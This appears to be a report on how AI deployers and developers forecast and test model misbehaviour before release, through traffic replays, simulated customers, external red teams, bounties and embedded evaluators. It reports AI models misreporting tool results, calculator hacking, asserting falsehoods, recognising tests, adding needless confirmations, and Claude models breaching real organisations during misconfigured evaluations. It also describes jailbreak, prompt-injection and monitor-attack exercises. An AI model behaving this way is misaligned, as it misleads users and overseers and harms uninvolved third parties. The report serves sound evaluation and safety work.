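The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as harassment, help with violence and lying about tool use. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so it contained nothing like the email assistant's work.

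The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared their replays with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, in which neither the old model nor the new one failed any of the test's prompts on extremism. Without these ties, the replays were right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. When smaller changes are included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

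### Forecasts and real rates for GPT-5.4

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They filed the first version before release in March 2026. They then improved the replay software and filed new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
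|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A firm that relies on tools would want to know in advance that its next model will misreport their results three times as often, as in the first row. But the overall result was disappointing. The replays were more accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 in only 11 of the 20 categories, and their average error wasn't lower. They were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, which isn't much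 use when the rate has barely changed.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across three of the releases. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and last year's rates would probably correlate well with this year's too.

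The replays estimated the rate better than Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories. The comparison barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected errors in the baselines after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmation.

### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of three.

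The errors could have come from a change in what users asked for, or from the replay differing from the real product in a way that changed the model's behaviour. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The largest errors remained, so the replay was the main cause. The researchers suspect the problem was that the software generating the answers differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. They estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

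A deployer that replays its own traffic could easily make the same mistake. For example, the email firm might test a new model with last month's system prompt, or with a mailbox search that returns 10 results when the live one returns 50.

Changes in what users ask still matter. In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain part of that. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get a broad range of conversations, but now think the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

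### Looking for misbehaviour that nobody had listed

Only the third step of the procedure, the audit, deals with unlisted hazards. When the researchers ran it on simulated conversations for GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking, so an audit at the time would have found the behaviour before release. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT during the period. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, the behaviour was fairly common, and they ran the test with hindsight.

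For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in as many as 0.003% of conversations. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations after release found none. The threshold assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The assumption about the audit is the weak point, because calculator hacking is the only evidence for it. Even if it holds, a system with a million conversations a day could have nearly 30 daily cases of a misbehaviour below the threshold, which the audit might not detect.

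The researchers also say that a replay of one million conversations will probably miss a disastrous failure that occurs once in ten million. They recommend keeping the older kind of test for such failures, in which testers deliberately choose difficult prompts. Replaying old conversations also won't reveal failures that depend on abilities no earlier model had.

### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

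Replays also cause less evaluation awareness than tests that people write by hand. Williams and colleagues examined this in GPT-5.2 by giving a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests were mostly from people doing homework or trying out what the model could do.

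The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning, because a model that can recognise a test may not think about being tested while it works. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, the model wrote that it was in an evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how someone might be checking or grading its work in 62% and 76% of those tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

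In the replays, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than in the traditional tests. However, this result comes from one model, and two of the measures work only if the model writes down its thinking. The finding gives deployers a good reason to test with real emails, which carry fewer signs of a test than anything a red team is likely to invent.

### Replaying the work of agents

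An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model use live tools could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. If the email firm replayed last month's work with the send tool switched on, its suppliers would get a second set of replies.

The OpenAI researchers used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it initially chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. A rate of 50% would mean the judge was guessing. The judge and the simulator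 were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have shared some blind spots.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. The forecast rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in half.

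That loss is surprisingly small for data that was two or three years old. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to spot deception. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. However, these results are for a general chatbot, and the researchers caution that public data might work less well for agents.

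### Nubank's simulated customers

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice at a deployer, the Brazilian digital bank Nubank. The bank has an agent that answers questions about bank cards, for example when a new card hasn't arrived. Before trying a change on real customers, the bank tests it on simulated ones. A language model plays a customer with a particular problem and writing style, and responds to the agent's replies. When the agent calls a tool, the simulator invents a plausible result and keeps it consistent for the rest of the conversation. The team decides in advance what improvement it expects, runs the old and new versions through the same simulation, and gives the new version a live trial only if it shows that improvement.

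The simulated customers weren't especially lifelike. Real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of conversations, compared with 22% for simulated customers. Bank staff who read a mixture of both correctly identified 84% of the real conversations and 70% of the simulated ones. But the simulation only has to rank versions in the right order. Among four versions already in use, it correctly identified the best and worst but swapped the middle two. The researchers call the correlation of 0.74 between simulated and real scores high, but with only four versions, unrelated scores would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about a quarter of the time.

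The live trials are better evidence that the method is useful. The team ran over 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of openly available models, and chose one from the Qwen family. In these simulations, the chosen model failed a check on looking up information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model it would replace, so the team improved the model's instructions before the trial. In live use, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

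An earlier trial had an even larger effect on satisfaction, but it compared a new agent with an older and narrower one, so the effect can't be attributed to the simulation alone. Both trials tested only changes that had passed the simulation, so they don't show how many good changes it rejected. Some of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, the company that makes the simulator.

The simulation stops when the agent calls a tool that changes something. Alcobaça and colleagues say that the behaviour of the bank's own systems remains untested, as do delays, lasting changes to records and side effects. If the agent correctly requested one replacement card and the card system sent two, the simulated conversation would show no error. The email firm's double order of chairs was this kind of failure, because it happened in an approval queue after the assistant had finished its work.

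### What a deployer can do without past traffic

A firm about to launch its first assistant has no conversations with an earlier version to replay, but it may still have the inputs. The email firm has years of old threads. With its staff's permission, it could run the assistant on last quarter's mail with the send tool disabled and compare the drafts with the replies people sent. That mail would contain the nested quotations missing from the firm's tests, and very likely one or two requests from suppliers to confirm a price rise.

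A firm without such an archive could start with simulated customers. The simulator Nubank used requires only a description of the agent and its tools, but Nubank also had 8,000 real conversations and used half to set up the simulators and half to check them. A newcomer can't assume its simulation will match reality as well as Nubank's did. Public collections of conversations such as WildChat are worth trying for a general chatbot, but probably not for an email assistant.

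The next source is a small pilot in which twenty employees could use the assistant for a month, with the assistant allowed only to draft. Their real requests would form the test set. The firm could pick 500 of them and have the assistant answer each 100 times, which makes 50,000 answers, or about five days of normal volume. That is enough to try the straight-line forecast if at least ten of the requests fail occasionally and someone can grade the answers reliably. The firm could rerun the same requests when the developer releases its next model.

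Whatever method the firm chooses, it should write down its forecast before launch, such as "no more than 20 wrong summaries a day". Monitoring can then show whether the forecast was right.

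## What external testers find and the access they need

A firm that writes its own forecast also decides which errors to count. The email firm could track wrong summaries for months without asking whether the assistant's polite replies were legally binding, which a lawyer or a supplier might ask immediately. External testing brings in such people, but their findings depend on what the firm lets them see, for how long, and whether they may discuss it afterwards.

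### Who tests from outside

The terms below are typical ones, and individual arrangements vary a lot.

| Tester | Access | Time | Pay | Who chooses them | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted red team | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes unreleased models and internal documents | Days to months | A fee | The company | Usually only with approval |
| Government institute | Often unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Weeks, often repeated | Public money | Institute and company, by agreement | Partial, often through the company's own report |
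| Bug bounty participant | The product or a special test version | As long as they like | Only for accepted findings | Anyone, or a list of invited people | Often only after a fix |
| Competition entrant | Test systems the organiser sets up | Weeks | Prizes | Anyone who signs up | The organiser publishes pooled results |
| Uninvited researcher | What any customer sees | As long as they like | None | Themselves | Free to publish, at their own legal risk |

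A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. Researchers can also report flaws without an offer or contract. Outsiders found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Large developers combine several of these. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that the US and UK institutes and three independent laboratories had assessed early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidate. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams use their own methods to study questions such as whether the model deceives its overseers.

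External testers who take no payment from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company while OpenAI was testing them. METR (2026) took no money from OpenAI for the work, but its team needed OpenAI's invitation to work on site.

### The arguments for and against outsiders

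Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) gave the usual argument for outside testers, which is that many of the most serious failures take special expertise, other languages or regional knowledge to find, and no internal team has all of these. If the email firm's red team tests only in English, it will learn little about how the assistant handles suppliers who write in Turkish.

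Outsiders also have different incentives. An employee who finds a flaw the week before launch makes trouble for colleagues, while a bounty participant gets paid for it. But the participant has little reason to report anything the bounty doesn't cover, which probably includes a clumsy commitment to a supplier.

One objection to external testing is that testers can have too little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident initially had two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they rated the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Their investigation also left out earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem.

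Outsiders often know little about the system, too. Someone with only a login to the email assistant would never see the approval queue that caused the double order of chairs. If the firm chooses its testers, even a well-meaning firm may pick people who think much like its own staff.

Through EXTRA, Microsoft is trying to widen the choice of external testers. It gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its red-teaming work. The gifts were modest where their size is known, with NYU (2026) and the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026) each receiving $25,000. Unrestricted funding protects the laboratories' independence, but it neither requires them to test Microsoft products nor gives them access to any. The NYU group's leaders include Sam Bowman, who audited the saboteur models at Anthropic, so a tester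 from outside one company may work closely with another.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

If an internal and an external team test the same system separately, the overlap between their findings says something about what both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake:

total flaws ≈ (flaws team A found × flaws team B found) ÷ flaws both found

Suppose the email firm's own team finds 12 flaws and an outside team finds 10, with four in common. The outside team found a third of the internal team's flaws. If its 10 flaws are also a third of the total, there are 30 in all. The two teams have found 18 different flaws, so 12 remain undiscovered.

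The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Two teams that work through the same public catalogue of attacks will find many of the same flaws. If they have eight in common, the formula gives a total of 15. The teams have already found 14, so the firm might conclude that it had nearly finished. Outsiders with a different background are valuable partly because they make this estimate less misleading.

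### The 2025 competition on attacking agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers from around the world attacked agents on an online platform for prize money. Each agent had a simulated job and rules to follow. In one example, an entrant got an agent acting as a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

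Entrants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3.3%, succeeded. The attempts weren't independent, because people repeated and adjusted what had nearly worked. If they had been independent, each with a 3.3% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

The researchers then turned successful attacks into a benchmark. Nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably safer. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks much better, as GPT-5.5 did in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. The 3.3% figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, because the testers, unlike ordinary employees, were trying to win a prize.

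The organisers had decided in advance which rules counted, so the successes were new triggers for hazards that were already listed. An entrant could not win by finding harmful agent behaviour that broke no listed rule.

These exercises have become much more demanding. At the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight chat models in 50-minute sessions and held more than 17,000 conversations, according to the organisers. The event brought in many people who had never tested a model before, but the chatbots lacked the tools of the 2025 agents, and 50 minutes is very little time to learn how a system fails.

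### What bounties have turned up

Anthropic ran one of the better documented bounties to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an offer of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

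In February 2025 Anthropic put a newer version online for anyone to attack. Anthropic reported that 339 people took part in about a week and four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The larger crowd may not explain the different results, because the newer version was also less strict than the first, which refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical to use. Still, a firm that had stopped after the first round might have taken 3,000 fruitless hours as stronger evidence of security than they were.

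The hours spent on a fruitless bounty can't be used in the rule of three, because participants choose their attempts. The hours show roughly how much effort an attack would take from people of similar skill, but they don't give a failure rate.

### Government institutes with deeper access

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and act as the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

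AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. It had received prototypes and internal information. Anthropic also gave the institutes several versions of its systems, and said one of their findings led it to restructure its safeguards.

The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to include, so the accounts are poor evidence of how often the institutes find serious flaws, but better evidence about the access testers need. In the ChatGPT Agent case, the testers had to combine weaknesses in ordinary software with weaknesses in the model, and people who tested only the model's answers would have missed this combination. Microsoft has since agreed to work with both institutes, and says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that its work with CAISI will include testing for unexpected behaviours.

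### Two developers test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August 2025. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at following the order of priority among instructions but less good at resisting jailbreaks.

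Both companies' models showed some sycophancy, which was already a familiar problem. The exercise was useful mainly because a developer can learn from a rival's tests that its own were too easy. VentureBeat reported that, according to Anthropic, designing test scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore them all.

The exercise is limited evidence for deployers. Competitors may be too harsh on each other or, if both want to look responsible, too polite. The tests used simulated high-stakes situations instead of ordinary work. Both companies had also released newer models by the time they published their results.

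### Three weeks inside the monitoring systems

Short engagements can be productive if testers see the inside of a system. METR lists two such exercises in 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for agents and found several novel vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also found a number of novel vulnerabilities. So the six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident may have been too few, but a visit doesn't have to last months.

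External reviewers can also test a company's argument that its system is safe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

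METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. But a firm that reached the right decision on poor evidence may make a mistake next time if it uses the same method.

For an earlier review in 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A deployer could offer an outside reviewer the same access at little expense. The email firm's reviewer might ask to see the 2,000 test summaries behind its error rate, and would immediately notice how tidy they were.

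### New failure modes and new examples of old ones

The word "novel" can mean that nobody had ever thought of a failure, or only that this company hadn't found it in this product.

| Exercise | What testers found | How new it was |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 agent competition | More than 60,000 broken rules | New triggers for listed harms |
| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | Two flaws that worked together | New flaws, though account takeover is a familiar harm |
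| OpenAI and Anthropic's mutual tests | Sycophancy and help with misuse | Known failures in models the tester hadn't built |
| METR's tests of monitoring | Several vulnerabilities at each company | Called novel, but in systems testers were asked to break |
| METR's review of a risk report | A miscounted answer and weak survey evidence | A flaw in the argument, not in the model |

None of these is clearly a harm that nobody had described before, though few of the exercises were designed to find one. External testers appear to be good at finding triggers and flawed assumptions. Whether they are better than insiders at finding unlisted hazards is mostly untested, because none of these exercises gave internal and external teams the same open-ended task and equal time.

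The email firm could account for this when it writes a contract. If it asks testers to make the assistant leak confidential mail, they will find triggers for a hazard the firm already knows. They might find the confirmed price rise if the firm instead asks them to spend a week as one of its suppliers and report what surprised them.

### Legal protection for uninvited testers

A researcher who tests a product without permission may break its terms of service, lose their account or face a lawsuit. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. Companies can still sue, and it is less clear how the policy applies to someone testing whether a model is biased.

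In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers for a legal promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts. Because criminals could also claim to be researchers, they suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, or that companies could give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

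In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues added proposals for what happens after someone finds a flaw:

- Researchers would file standard reports stating which system they tested, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it might harm.
- Companies would run disclosure programmes covering more than conventional security flaws, with legal protection and, where suitable, rewards.
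- A coordinating body would pass each report to everyone it affects, since the same flaw often exists in several companies' systems.

The last proposal matters for deployers. If an outsider discovers that the email assistant leaks salary tables, the cause might be the developer's model, the email provider's search or the firm's own permission settings. The outsider can't tell which, and a report to one company may never reach the others.

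Companies have adopted parts of this. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it. In March OpenAI opened a bounty for safety flaws, including hijacked agents, but a hijacking has to work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold keeps the number of reports manageable, but it excludes failures that happen once in a thousand attempts, which a busy deployer would see every day.

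The email firm could publish a page with a contact address, a list of what people may test, and a promise not to sue testers who keep to that list. NCSC and CISA recommend giving testers this kind of permission, and ETSI requires a disclosure policy. But the firm's promise doesn't bind the model's developer or the email provider, so the firm should say which tests would involve their systems.

### The evaluators pledged in September 2026

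On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators differ from ordinary external ones because they work inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's, watch models during training and talk directly to staff.

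Anthropic has the more extensive arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

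OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably between evaluators and between the two companies.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six people with employee-like access; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
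| Accenture's AI business, Faculty, at Anthropic | Red teaming, alignment and safeguards | Early stage; Anthropic pays directly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own controls | Six people for four months; may explain the limits of its access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site, with approved materials and staff |
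| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses models during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the OpenAI tasks, as do two of the evaluators: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

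### Disputes over access and independence

Several researchers think OpenAI's pilots fall short of Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An employee who wants to report that a manager overruled a safety warning would have good reason to avoid going through OpenAI.

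OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It said they can ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots don't meet the pledge. That seems right, at least if "employee-like" means the kind of access METR has at Anthropic.

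Financial ties between evaluators and developers raise other doubts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it easier to do without a developer's fees, but few other evaluators could count on such funding.

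Companies have a reason to limit access, because every outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another place to steal them from. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence about risk, so a company that decides alone what to redact could hide embarrassing findings along with trade secrets.

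For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning with METR. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. This is a workable compromise that gets outsiders much closer to the evidence, though readers have to trust that the companies didn't select facts to make themselves look good.

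Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. It warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A claim such as "our monitoring would catch an agent that copied its own weights" gives the evaluator and the developer something specific to argue about. But an evaluator who only checks claims may miss hazards that no claim covers.

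Most of these pilots are too new to judge by their results. Even good results would help the email firm only indirectly, because the evaluators study severe risks from frontier models, not errors in supplier correspondence. Still, if they publicly reported that a model conceals mistakes from its monitors, the firm would benefit from knowing that before renting the model.

### Promises and legal duties

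The September pledges were voluntary. Leading developers agreed the same month to work with independent external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, from July 2025, is more specific. It is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Developers that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess these models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent assessment if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators.

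The code also asks signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release. None of this requires the email firm to hire anyone, because the firm trains no model. ETSI's recommendation to use independent testers applies more directly to the firm, but it is not a requirement.

### When the test itself does damage

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations during cyber security evaluations. The models were meant to attack practice targets in a sealed environment, but it was connected to the open internet. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three organisations were affected and that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed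 or confirmed breaches of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations in 2026.

The people affected by these breaches had no part in the tests. Testers looking for dangerous behaviour give a model the chance to show it, and they often switch off safeguards to see what the model can do. If there is a gap in the test's containment, the test can cause the kind of attack it was meant to prevent, and more capable models are more likely to find such a gap.

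Anthropic paused external cyber security testing while it reviewed how to contain its models. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic resumed testing with new safety controls, which the company described on 31 August. METR began an investigation of the Claude incidents. OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators include a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, which reduces the chance of a leak but gives the company more control over how the evaluators work.

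A deployer can cause the same kind of accident on a smaller scale. Suppose the email firm hires a red team and gives it a copy of the assistant with last year's mail. If the copy still has a working send tool, a successful attack could send real salary tables to a supplier. The firm should fill the mailboxes with mail about invented people and block outgoing mail at the server rather than rely on an instruction in the system prompt. Before the testers arrive, someone should check that a message sent from the copy to their own private address doesn't arrive.

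## What practitioners report about looking for failures

In company reports, interviews and surveys, red teamers have described what their tests usually find and what usually happens to the results. They mostly chose what to disclose, and nobody has compared their accounts with a full list of the flaws in the systems they tested.

### Microsoft's scheme for describing a failure

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported in January 2025 that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products between 2021 and October 2024. Some of the products were models on their own, and others were assistants or plugins that contained a model.

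The team describes every failure by its system, actor, technique, weakness and impact. In one example, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's email, similar to the email firm's, and the actor is a scammer. The technique is a prompt injection that makes the assistant show a malicious link, and the weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware on the user's computer.

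When the team plans an operation, it starts from possible impacts instead of from attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this makes the findings more likely to matter in the real world. The testers look at what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, where an invented detail does far more harm. Once the testers have chosen an impact, they work backwards to the ways somebody could cause it.

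The email firm might write down "we owe money we never agreed to pay" and ask who could cause this. A fraudster could, but so could an honest supplier who asks the assistant to confirm a price rise. Microsoft's scheme covers the supplier because an actor needn't intend harm. Someone still has to think of the debt first, just as someone using STPA has to list the losses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that anticipating impacts is often hard.

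### Three of Microsoft's cases

| | Video application | Chatbot | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Attacker | User in distress | Average user |
| Technique | Uploads a doctored file | Talks about grief or self-harm over several turns | Asks for pictures of people without giving their gender |
| Weakness | Outdated software | Poor safety training | Bias in the model |
| Impact | Access to internal resources | Harm to the user's mental health | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes |

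The flaw in the video application came from an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for processing video, and had nothing to do with the application's model. The testers could use a doctored playlist file to make the server send requests to internal addresses and return details of what it found there, an attack known as server-side request forgery. The engineers updated FFmpeg and cut the component off from the network. An ordinary check for outdated software would probably have caught this flaw, which a tester who only typed prompts would have missed.

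The testers played chatbot users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or said they intended to harm themselves. Testers in these roles have to recognize a bad answer, which is much less obvious than a server leaking an address. The team was therefore working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines with examples of acceptable and risky replies.

For the image generator, the testers wrote prompts that did not specify gender, such as "Secretary talking to boss in a conference room". One picture of a male boss could not establish a pattern, so they ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

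Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how well the chatbot performed or how many of the bosses were men. Their cases show how to look for a kind of failure, but not how common it was.

The distressed user and the person who wants a picture of an office aren't trying to make the system fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

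### Harms without a benchmark and work without an end

Benchmarks can measure only harms that somebody has already defined, so the Microsoft team treats red teaming as separate from benchmarking. When newer models seemed likely to be more persuasive, the team asked what a scammer could do with one. The testers wrote a prompt that told the model nobody would be harmed and described some persuasion techniques. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to create an automated system for scamming people by phone.

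Once a red team has described a new harm, other people can write a benchmark for it. They can then use the benchmark to compare many models, which red teaming does badly because it takes so much human work.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also claim that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, partly for economic reasons. Somebody with enough money and patience can break into almost anything, so defenders try to make an attack cost more than it would earn. They do this through repeated rounds of testing and repair, and each repair may introduce a new weakness. Laws can raise the cost further, but they will keep changing. The team hopes that better defences will make prompt injection much less troublesome, as they did with the buffer overflow, a programming error that was a constant source of break-ins in the early 2000s.

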